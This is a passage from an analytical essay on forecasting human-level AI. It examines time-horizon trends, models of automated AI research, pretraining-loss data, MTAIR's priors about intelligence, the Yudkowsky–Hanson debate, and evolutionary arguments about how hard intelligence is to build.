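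A gain from reinforcement learning may not last. In December 2025, one of the developers of the AI Futures Project's model argued that companies would soon be unable to expand reinforcement learning so quickly, because it would take up most of their training compute. He expected the pace to return towards its long-run average around then, but it had not done so by November 2026. The 3.6-month figure is close to the 3.5 months that *METR Time Horizons* reports for models from 2024 and 2025.

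The longest horizons are also the hardest to measure. In the January 2026 version of its test, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. It called the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Correcting these problems could change the estimated doubling time, but the correction would have to be large to bring it back to seven months.

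If the current pace continues, a slowdown in chips might come too late to affect some milestones. Public models now reach task lengths of up to 27 hours. A month of work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in the second half of 2027, well before the 2033 that Whitfill and colleagues projected and before the slowdown in their projection begins, around 2028. Their argument still applies to later milestones, such as tasks that take years.

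### Two models of automated research

The AI Futures Model estimates when coding will be automated by adjusting the time-horizon trend for changes in compute, labour and automation. It then adds research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, to estimate when AI could replace the remaining researchers. Finally, it projects whether progress keeps accelerating after that.

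The shape of the time-horizon trend matters most for the date of automated coding. The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less effort than the last. With one developer's settings, switching to a plain exponential delays automated coding by five years, to 2034. According to METR's note about its simpler model, changing how quickly doublings get easier can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

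Compute has a smaller effect on that date. When the AI Futures Project revised its previous model, slower projected growth in compute and staff together delayed the date by about one year, and including experimental compute delayed it by another. In most simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards general AI. The revisions only partly show what a real slowdown would do, because they changed several things at once and didn't halve the growth of compute.

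After AI has automated coding, experimental compute becomes more of a bottleneck because many more artificial coders share it. The model treats labour and compute as slight complements (ρ around −0.15). In its median case, if research taste improved but compute and coding did not, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last, so the acceleration would not last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings would get faster even under those conditions. Slower hardware growth therefore matters more for the speed of progress after automated coding than for the date of automated coding.

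METR's simpler model has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and it doesn't use time horizons. Its two equations are:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

f = σ(v(log CS − log E₅₀))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans do only the rest, so when f reaches 90%, the same staff can put ten times as much effort into each remaining task. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises as models improve.

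The median forecast is that f passes 99% in 2032. In METR's sensitivity analysis, stronger diminishing returns to software research (a higher β) and slower automation (a lower v) delay this most. Raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on v. How the model weights labour and compute matters little, because both grow quickly in it.

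That result doesn't show that hardware is unimportant, because the analysis varied the parameters around one fixed path for compute, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and gradually more slowly after that. With every parameter at the middle of its range, the equations reach 99% in early 2033 on this path, but only around 2040 if compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale from 2026 onwards.

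The delay is so long because compute affects progress in this model in two ways. Fewer chips mean fewer experiments, which slows software progress. A smaller amount of effective compute also means less capable models, which take over fewer tasks and so free up less human labour. By this calculation, the simple model's date depends more on hardware than the AI Futures Model's coding date does, although the two dates are for different milestones.

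### Has progress outrun compute?

Developers have recently published some data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives results for OpenAI's models and argues that better prediction underlies most advances in AI. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's scale, where lower is better. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76.

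*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown instead.

Better algorithms could explain the break, but so could hardware. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem, which let it use two years of ordinary human research at once, along with compute it had already built up. If that is right, the fall in loss came partly from putting a backlog of hardware to use, which would support the link between hardware and progress.

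The long flat stretch before the break fits this account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. He also mentions a concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. Knowing each model's training compute would largely settle the question, because we could then see how much of the drop remains after accounting for scale.

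Loss also doesn't capture progress from later stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), who published a similar curve for Anthropic, stresses that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). OpenAI's models therefore became more capable during the flat stretch in its curve.

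METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers more direct evidence about research. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the underlying benchmark estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4.

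Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may have begun to improve faster in late 2025 because Anthropic adopted reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Most people credit that technique for a speedup of similar size at OpenAI in 2024, when its models began to improve about twice as fast and coding agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic had no such speedup that year. METR agrees that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed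 in late 2025, so the disagreement is mainly about 2026.

A rough calculation suggests that AI labour would have to be quite powerful to explain a doubling in the pace of progress by itself. Suppose capability rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and compute and algorithms start out improving at the rates in the earlier example. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve 3.4 times as fast for the pace of progress to double. That takes about six times as much research labour if labour has 67% of the weight, and more than 300 times as much if its weight is at the middle of the range in METR's simpler model.

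By mid-2026, Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In *Notes*, METR's index of research notes, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this implied coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A sixfold gain is conceivable from there, but a 300-fold gain is very hard to believe. Either labour matters more than the simple model assumes, or something other than labour caused a good part of the acceleration.

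### Can AI researchers replace chips?

The evidence from Anthropic concerns what happens when labour increases and compute keeps growing. It doesn't test a hardware slowdown, which nobody has observed with current models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a doubling of speed from more labour as ruling out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, but he thinks bottlenecks could still appear once labour has grown much further relative to compute. That seems right, because at ρ = −0.15, for instance, the loss compared with a Cobb–Douglas function is slight for the first doubling of labour and grows with each further doubling.

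AI labour also needs hardware. A company that replaces researchers with agents has to run those agents on chips that could otherwise train models or test ideas, and it needs large training runs to make the next agents more capable. More efficient software reduces the compute needed for both. But if compute grows slowly, the company has to divide it between agents thinking about experiments and the experiments themselves.

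AI assistance therefore probably makes algorithmic progress less dependent on hardware over the next year or two, while agents can take over work that people do now. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. After that, the dependence could return, and it might be stronger if software does most of the research labour and runs on the same chips as the experiments.

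Another shared crux is whether AI is causing the speed-up. If it is, better models make research faster, which produces better models, and the pace could increase even while hardware growth slows. If the speed-up instead came from Anthropic catching up on reinforcement learning and OpenAI fixing its pretraining, the gains happen once and then the pace falls back. Forecasters who extend the 3.6-month trend and those who assume a large boost from AI assistance when modeling research progress would then both predict HLMI too early, because both would be treating one-time gains as lasting.

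## How do beliefs about the nature of intelligence enter the forecasts?

Nobody can yet measure how much harder it is to build a machine at the human level than one slightly below it, so forecasters reason from comparable cases. Someone who thinks a small change in primate brains produced human intelligence may expect a small change in software to produce it in machines, while someone who sees intelligence as a large collection of separate skills will expect slow work on each of them. These beliefs enter forecasts through choices that look technical, such as how much weight to give different estimates of the compute required. Like the projection of compute, they can change the results of several forecasting methods at once.

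### MTAIR's priors module

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* begins its model with a module of analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, which has four outputs. The first is whether marginal intelligence improvements, meaning further steps up in a system's general ability, are difficult around HLMI, judged by the effort each step takes. The second is whether they become much more difficult beyond HLMI, which the team defined as difficulty increasing exponentially or faster. The third is whether intelligence has a practical upper limit not far above the human level. The fourth is whether further gains are limited by existing intelligence or by something external, such as the time physical experiments take.

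Only the difficulty of improvements around HLMI has much effect on MTAIR's dates. The team used the other outputs mainly to study what happens after HLMI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which describes that part of the model, defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI progress until it becomes almost vertical over a large range. For this to happen through software, improvements must not become much harder, there must be no limit just above the human level, and intelligence must be the bottleneck.

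The team drew on five sources of analogy, with about a dozen claims between them:

| Source | Claims that would suggest improvements are easy |
|---|---|
| Human evolution | Our ancestors became much smarter without hugely more selection for intelligence; their intelligence accelerated |
| The brain | The small genome implies a simple design; neuroscience points to one basic algorithm; small random changes can greatly improve human thinking |
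| Human culture and history | The scientific method suddenly gave people more control over nature; human science has limits that machines would escape; organisations waste much of their members' intelligence |
| Machine learning | Systems such as GPT-3 gain broad abilities from scale or minor changes; a few breakthrough papers receive most citations; the success of learning systems suggests simple underlying algorithms |
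| History of AI | General methods that use more compute have beaten methods built on human knowledge (the "bitter lesson") |

The module also contains general priors, for example about whether "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and whether it makes sense to rank minds by it. The researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is too specialised for such rankings. In MTAIR, agreeing with him implies that intelligence has, in effect, an upper limit near the human level.

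### How an analogy becomes evidence

MTAIR combines the claims with a naive Bayes classifier. For each claim, the user estimates how likely it would be in a world where improvements are easy and in a world where they are hard. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence, and the classifier multiplies the ratios for all the claims.

For example, suppose the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, has a 60% chance of being uniform throughout if improvements are easy and a 30% chance if they are hard. If a forecaster who starts at even odds learns that it is uniform, the two-to-one ratio raises their probability that improvements are easy to 67%. If they learn that it is not uniform, the ratio is 40 to 70, and their probability falls to 36%. If they are only 80% sure that it is uniform, their probability should be 0.8 × 67% + 0.2 × 36%, or 61%.

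The MTAIR model separates the truth of a claim about the brain from its relevance to machines. Neuroscientists can investigate whether the neocortex is uniform, but they have no special knowledge of what that implies for software. A forecaster who thinks it implies nothing would give a claim about software the same probability, say 50%, whether or not the neocortex is uniform, and better neuroscience would not change that number. Two people can therefore agree on every biological fact and still disagree about HLMI. The MTAIR team thought relevance was often more uncertain than truth.

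### Counting one species three times

The classifier is "naive" because it assumes that the claims are independent once we know whether improvements are easy or hard. Suppose a forecaster starts from even odds, and each of the five sources favours "easy" two to one. The result depends heavily on how many separate pieces of evidence they are:

| How the five sources count | Odds on "easy" | Probability |
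|---|---|---|
| Five separate pieces of evidence | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| Evolution, brain and culture count as one | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| The two sources about AI also count as one | 4 to 1 | 80% |

There is a good case for merging the human sources, because the evidence from evolution, the brain and culture all comes from a single species. Suppose our ancestors happened on an unusual brain design. Their intelligence would have risen quickly, their brains would look like modest variations on an ape's, and science would eventually have followed. All three analogies would then favour "easy" because of that one design, even though it would be hard to reproduce in machines. The two AI sources also overlap, since deep learning is one of the main examples of the bitter lesson.

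Merging them completely is probably too strict, because the waste of intelligence in large organisations has little to do with the size of the genome. If the correlation is 0.7 among the human sources and 0.5 between the AI sources, the formula for the effective number of forecasts gives 1.25 + 1.33 = 2.58 separate pieces of evidence. The odds are then 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

The problem gets worse if the classifier counts each claim separately. If twelve claims each favour "easy" by only 1.5 to 1, the combined odds are 130 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. Near duplicates are also easy to add. A member of the MTAIR team later said that the brain section should also have included the claim that the human brain looks like a scaled-up version of a more generic primate brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses nearly the same observation in an argument about evolution in *Intelligence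 Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

Double counting here also makes forecasting methods look less correlated than they are. Suppose two methods both give dates 15 years later if improvements are hard, and their other errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 7.5 years each. If the probability of "easy" is p, uncertainty about this question adds a shared error to both methods, with a standard deviation of 15√(p(1 − p)) years. At 80% that is 6 years, so the correlation between the methods is 0.39 and they count as 1.44 independent forecasts. At 97% it is only 2.6 years, the correlation falls to about 0.1, and they seem to count as 1.8. A forecaster who counts the analogies as separate evidence is therefore too sure that improvements are easy, and will also give too much weight to agreement between the two methods.

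### The arrows into MTAIR's pathways

MTAIR's graph contains all the links described here. In the deep-learning pathway, a user who thinks improvements are easy gives more weight to the lower biological anchors. If a project's compute by 2035 would meet only the lower anchors, its chance of having enough by then equals the weight on those anchors. Raising the weight from 40% to 70% would raise the chance by the same amount, without changing the compute projection.

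Some claims affect a particular anchor directly. If neuroscience suggests that the brain has a simple design, the human-lifetime anchor gets more weight, because evolution presumably did less to prepare a newborn's brain for learning. If the small size of the genome points to a simple design, the genome anchor gets more weight. Extrapolated test scores get more weight if human-level scores on current tests would amount to HLMI, or if machine learning already shows easy gains, since the trend is then more likely to continue to the human level.

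Beliefs about intelligence affect forecasts about data as well as compute. Under the hard paths hypothesis, few environments select straightforwardly for general intelligence. If this is true, simulated evolution could run for a very long time in the wrong virtual world and produce only clever specialists, and a deep-learning system trained on the wrong data could end up similarly narrow. Both pathways might then have enough compute long before they have suitable environments or data. MTAIR makes the hypothesis less likely if improvements are easy, and more likely if evolution had to pass some extremely improbable step between the first neurons and human intelligence. Our existence doesn't rule out such a step, because observers like us would exist only on planets where it happened.

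The hypothesis also becomes more likely if intelligence needs embodiment, meaning a real or simulated body that can act on its surroundings. Some researchers think a system can only learn what words refer to, or how objects behave, by acting. Others expect training on text, images and sound together to be enough. In MTAIR, embodiment is more likely to be necessary if general intelligence is not a coherent idea, because abilities would then develop only for particular tasks in particular surroundings. Embodiment also affects the compute requirement. If it is unnecessary, engineers could replace a detailed virtual world with much simpler tasks and leave out most of what an animal's brain does all day.

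Several other pathways need new software. MTAIR assumes that hybrids of deep learning and symbolic AI, and software inspired by cognitive science, are both more likely to work if improvements are easy. For brain-like designs, the main question is whether engineers can change the brain's architecture without ruining it, which also depends on how easy improvements are. The team admitted that it did not know how best to model progress in hybrid or cognitive-science software, so those two assumptions are little more than placeholders.

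A single discovery about the brain could therefore change the classifier's result, the weight on the human-lifetime anchor, the chance of an improbable step in evolution, and the prospects of two kinds of brain-inspired software. Nearly all of these changes would move the forecast in the same direction. Belief in the bitter lesson is an exception. It makes improvements look easier in general but hybrid software less promising, because that software relies on the kind of hand-built structure that has tended to lose. Forecasts of brain emulation depend little on such beliefs, unless researchers must understand how the mind works to check that an emulation is running properly.

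Beliefs about intelligence also affect how much MTAIR lowers the chance of very early dates to account for the absence of disruption so far. This adjustment is smaller if a sudden jump is likely. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews one argument for a jump: humans are far more successful than other hominids, although little evolutionary time separates them. In MTAIR, a jump is more likely if improvements are easy, since that suggests few breakthroughs remain (at most two new paradigms as large as deep learning and nine smaller advances). The last breakthrough would then cover a large part of the distance.

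Easy improvements near the human level don't necessarily mean that HLMI will come early, however. One reader of the module pointed out that HLMI might depend on a single insight that nobody has had yet. Current systems would then not lead to HLMI, and progress would be fast only after someone had the insight. MTAIR's links mostly treat "easy" as a reason for earlier dates, which makes more sense if the important insight has already happened than if it is still missing.

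### Beliefs about intelligence in the other methods

MTAIR has no arrows from its priors module to its base rates or its extrapolations. The links in this part are inferences from how those methods work.

Forecasters who use base rates have to choose a reference class, and their choice depends on what they think building intelligence is like. MTAIR's example uses a set of ambitious scientific projects. Someone who thinks HLMI needs one key discovery could argue that only nuclear energy is comparable, which makes m = 8 in MTAIR's formula. Someone who expects a long series of separate problems could keep only the internet and cancer projects, which together had one success in 80 years, so m = 80.

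In 1956 these choices would have given yearly chances of 12.5% and 1.25%, a tenfold difference. For 2027 they give 1.3% and 0.7%, because 71 years of failure now outweigh the initial assumption. But the choice of start date also depends on beliefs about intelligence. Someone who thinks intelligence mainly requires enormous amounts of compute could date the first serious attempt to the rise of deep learning around 2012. The chances for 2027 are then 4.3% and 1.1%, so the choice of class again makes a large difference, roughly fourfold.

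The important belief for extrapolations is whether intelligence is one ability or many. When MTAIR extrapolates from subfields of AI, the user has to decide how many of them must reach human level for HLMI. If abilities have a common basis, success in half of the subfields might soon lead to success in the rest. But if each ability needs its own machinery, HLMI won't arrive until nearly all of the subfields reach human level, including the slowest.

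Models of automated research depend on two outputs that MTAIR uses only after HLMI: whether improvements become much harder, and whether intelligence is the bottleneck. The first is close to what β represents in METR's simpler model, and the date that model gives is sensitive to β. The second resembles the dispute about whether artificial researchers can substitute for chips. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) analyses the same problem for research in general. In its model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Because AI already does some AI research, beliefs about these two questions now affect the date of HLMI as well as what follows it.

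Forecasters can also use an analogy to estimate an input to a compute-based model. Davidson's model of automated research needs an estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the model, suggests that chimpanzees might be unable to do 20% of the tasks even if evolution had optimised them for it. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses, so tripling the size of an AI model might be enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. If training data grow in proportion to model size, this requires about nine times as much effective compute. At the earlier example's growth rate of 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, that increase would take about ten months. Davidson's best guess is a 10,000-fold increase, which would take three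 and a half years.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years in AI research, debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. They mainly argued about what would happen after AI reached the human level, but their priors also lead to different forecasts of when it will get there.

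Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence improves easily once the basic design is right. He points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also expects each step to be easier for human engineers than it was for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead. If they took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another ninety to reach human level.

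This argument implies a shorter final stage but not when that stage will begin, and Yudkowsky did not claim to know. "I don't know which decade and you don't know either," he wrote in 2013. He put little trust in compute thresholds. Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2008 without becoming intelligent, and Yudkowsky considered the amount of hardware required far more uncertain than the pace of Moore's law. His distribution was very wide, but its median was still 45 years earlier than the researcher Carl Shulman's.

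Hanson thinks a mind needs a great deal of content, which many people have to build piece by piece. In the debate he dismissed the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture would produce human-level intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites evidence that innovation consists mostly of many small advances and that citations are not unusually concentrated in any academic field. He therefore expects plenty of warning before human-level AI. TheBlaze's *When will computers be smarter than humans* quotes his view that artificial general intelligence probably won't arrive until 2150. He recalls that impressive demonstrations drew him into AI in 1983 and says similar ones have appeared in every decade since 1950.

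Hanson's best-known forecast extrapolates progress in subfields. He asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years, and a typical answer was 5–10%. At a constant pace, covering the rest would take 180 to 380 years. In *AI Progress Estimate* he concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

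This forecast depends mostly on the assumption that the pace of progress is constant. If a subfield has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years and its pace then doubles every twenty years, it needs about 49 more years instead of 180. The survey gives little support for this assumption. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that Hanson surveyed about fifteen people. Of the nine whose views on the pace are known, four said progress was speeding up, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing down. AI Impacts also compared simple extrapolations from different surveys, and got 372 years from Hanson's answers but 36 from a larger survey.

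At least one of the individual estimates now looks too pessimistic. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, told Hanson that her field had come 5% of the way in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. In a later informal test, a language model from OpenAI solved nine of ten letter puzzles of the kind she had used in her research. Solving these puzzles is not the same as human-level analogical reasoning, but one would not expect a field moving at a few percent per decade to get that far so soon.

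Each set of priors affects several methods at once:

| Part of the forecast | Yudkowsky's priors | Hanson's priors |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (inferred) | More weight on the lower ones | Less weight on the lower ones |
| Hybrid and brain-inspired software (inferred) | More likely to work soon | Slow to build |
| Extrapolated progress | Past trends should speed up once AI does the research | At least a century to go |
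| Reference class | AI is too unlike past cases for a base rate to be reliable | Past changes in the growth of the world economy |
| Adjustment for missing disruption (inferred) | Small, because a sudden jump is likely | Large, because there should be plenty of warning |

Adjusting for missing disruption can lead two people to different forecasts even when their other methods agree. Suppose both start with a 20% chance of HLMI within five years, and then see little disruption. Someone with Hanson's priors might think there was only a 20% chance of seeing so little if HLMI were that near, and a 90% chance otherwise, which would lower their forecast to 5%. Someone who expects a jump might put the two chances at 80% and 90%, and would only go down to 18%.

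Yudkowsky objects that people who take the outside view all seem to choose different reference classes. Ray Kurzweil used Moore's law. An online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true. Hanson chose the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He judged from their timing that another such transition was perhaps already overdue and would be substantially overdue within a century.

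Hanson's two outside views therefore imply different dates, but both could be right if something other than hand-built AI causes the next transition. In the future Hanson describes, emulations (software copies of human brains) do the work, and people can make more of them as fast as they can buy computers. Emulation needs no theory of how intelligence works, so it could arrive while ordinary AI was still centuries away. MTAIR would count it as HLMI, but Hanson's survey of AI subfields did not measure progress towards it.

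## What do evolution and the human brain show about how hard intelligence is to build?

Humans are the only known case of human-level intelligence, so forecasters study how it arose and how the human brain works. Three of MTAIR's five sources of analogy concern humans. Most of the biological anchors also depend on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs.

### The evolutionary argument

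Blind selection produced human intelligence. If engineers can do at least as well as blind selection, they should be able to produce it too, at a cost no greater than evolution's. Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the argument in four steps:

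1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably build it before long.

Few people dispute step 1, and Shulman and Bostrom grant step 4. Step 3 needs evidence from outside biology, because evolution doesn't show that engineers are good at finding designs. Anyone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the argument from evolution, because engineers that capable might solve even problems that natural selection could not.

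Another version replaces step 3 with the claim that engineers could rerun evolution on fast enough computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power this would take from the number of neurons alive at any time, which they put at 10²⁵, based on about 10¹⁹ insects with as many neurons each as a fruit fly, plus an allowance for other animals. Simulating a billion years of evolution at that scale within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron has to be. (Their stated inputs seem to give about 10³⁴ at the low end.) The largest known data centre performs roughly 1.5×10²¹ FLOP per second, so even the lowest figure is almost seven billion times its speed.

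The computation required is therefore bounded, but the bound is too high to be of much practical use. Engineers could lower it because most of the evolutionary process was wasteful. Evolution selected for immune systems as well as brains, kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and often selected against intelligence, which uses energy and delays maturity. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Simulating the animals' surroundings would require additional computation.

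### Would we notice if evolution had been lucky?

The fact that intelligence evolved may support step 2 less than it seems to, because intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is called an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, any intelligent observers will find that it evolved on theirs. We therefore may not be able to infer from our existence alone whether intelligence evolves easily or only with extraordinary luck.

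Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence of how easily intelligence evolves depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy. Suppose intelligence arises either on one in ten planets with life or on one in a million. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that group comes from a planet where intelligence arose, whichever rate is correct, so our existence favours neither.

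Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. The first hypothesis produces 100,000 times as many, so its odds rise by a factor of 100,000. Step 2 then holds almost regardless of what biologists find, which many people would count against the assumption. The assumption also requires anyone who gives some chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to be certain that we live in one. Forecasters who want to use evidence from the fossil record have to adopt the self-sampling assumption instead.

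### What clever animals can and cannot show

Under the self-sampling assumption, abilities that evolved more than once are useful evidence, because our existence did not require the extra cases. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and hide food from thieves. Elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in intelligence. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal is therefore probably not very hard.

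These cases cannot rule out luck that all the lineages shared. Neurons evolved only once, according to Shulman and Bostrom, and their evolution might have been very unlikely. The common ancestor might also have had some unremarkable feature that later proved essential. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but all of them use proteins that the common ancestor already had.

Crows and elephants may not be fully independent cases either. Some older fossil data suggest that land animals' brains stopped growing relative to their bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, and began again only after the mass extinction that ended it. If that is right, the same asteroid impact helped larger brains evolve in the ancestors of crows, elephants and humans, and octopuses would be more independent evidence.

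These animals also don't show how hard it is to get from a crow's abilities to a person's. No other living species has done it, but that isn't evidence that it is hard, because the first species to succeed might prevent others from following. It is also unclear whether an octopus's kind of intelligence could develop into ours. Similarly, a chess program can beat every human at chess, but nobody can make it a general reasoner by making it better at chess.

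The timing of intelligence on Earth suggests that evolution could have depended on a few very lucky steps, but probably not on hundreds. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, each of which would usually take longer than the whole time a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and might have stayed habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among similar planets where intelligence arises in time, the share where it arises as early as it did here is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ, which is 80% for one hard step, about 22% for seven and 1% for twenty.

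The same model implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This is only partly reassuring, because if there was such a step, it might be the one still missing from machines.

### What luck does to the compute estimate

MTAIR adds the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons to the computation needed to simulate their surroundings. It then multiplies the sum by a factor for evolutionary luck and divides by a speed-up for human engineering. The luck factor is roughly the number of Earth-like planets that evolve life as complex as a jellyfish for each one that evolves a technological species.

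For example, Cotra estimates that evolution used about 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. If engineers can be ten billion times as efficient, the requirement falls to 10³¹ FLOP. But if evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one planet in a thousand, engineers should expect to need about a thousand attempts, which raises the requirement to 10³⁴ FLOP. Meeting this higher requirement takes 4.3 years longer if training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, or 17 years longer if budgets stay flat and chips improve 1.49-fold a year.

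Multiplying the whole computation to account for luck is probably too pessimistic in some cases. Engineers can save a simulation and restart it from any point. If the unlikely step falls in the last 1% of the computation and they can recognise when they have reached it, they repeat only that part a thousand times, and the total computation rises about 11-fold. Some kinds of luck require no extra computation. If Earth was special because its climate stayed stable, engineers can simulate a stable climate, and MTAIR sets the factor to 1.

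A forecaster who is unsure how large a factor to apply for luck should consider each possible factor separately rather than average them. If they think factors of 1 and 1,000 are equally likely, the average of about 500 would imply a long delay for certain, even though they see a 50% chance of no delay.

### Did our ancestors improve quickly, or did selection push harder?

Intelligence seems to have risen much faster in the human line after it split from the chimpanzee line than it did in earlier primates. Yudkowsky and others take this as evidence that intelligence is easy to improve near the human level. The inference depends on how strongly evolution was selecting for intelligence at the time.

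If ability rose three times as fast as before while selection for intelligence stayed the same, improvements had become easier. But if selection had also become five times as strong, each unit of selection produced only three-fifths as much improvement as before, so improvements had become harder.

There are good reasons to think selection did become stronger. Intelligence and hands that can make tools each make the other more useful to an animal. Long lives, varied diets, large social groups, language and learning from others probably reinforced intelligence in the same way. Genetic studies that Shulman and Bostrom cite found that adaptive selection has recently accelerated in humans, but the studies cover all traits, so they don't show how much of the selection was for intelligence.

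People who think intelligence is easy to improve can instead point to acceleration within the human lineage, which would be surprising if each step became rapidly harder. But stone tools and, much later, farming show what whole societies could do, and a society can advance without any change in its members' brains because each generation learns from earlier ones. Unless selection also rose steeply, the record seems to rule out a steep rise in difficulty just below the human level, but it doesn't show that the difficulty fell.

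### Is the brain a simple design?

The neocortex looks fairly similar throughout. If every part of it runs much the same learning procedure, engineers may need to find only one. Researchers redirected signals from the eyes of young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally relays sound, and the hearing regions began to process visual signals. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes, apparently using brain regions that others use for sight.

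However, each function is usually in the same place in different people's brains, which suggests that the regions are not fully interchangeable. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his research for Open Philanthropy, says that the idea of highly specialised cortical regions seems to have lost favour among neuroscientists. This makes a common procedure more plausible, but that procedure could still be complicated. The cortex is also only part of the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the cortex at about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and the cerebellum, at the back of the head, at 69 billion.

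In 2009, Frederico Azevedo and colleagues concluded from cell counts that the human brain has about as many cells as one would expect of a primate brain its size. If people are clever largely because they have a scaled-up primate brain, that favours the view that machine intelligence will be easy to improve, since engineers can buy more computing hardware. But a cell count doesn't show how the cells are connected, and language and mathematics may have required a change in those connections.

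Neurons and their connections also differ between groups of animals, so a forecaster who treats neurons as a unit of intelligence would be comparing different things. Some whales and dolphins have more neurons than people, but their cortex is thin, with widely spaced cells and slow connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in macaque cortex receive two to five times fewer connections than those of mice.

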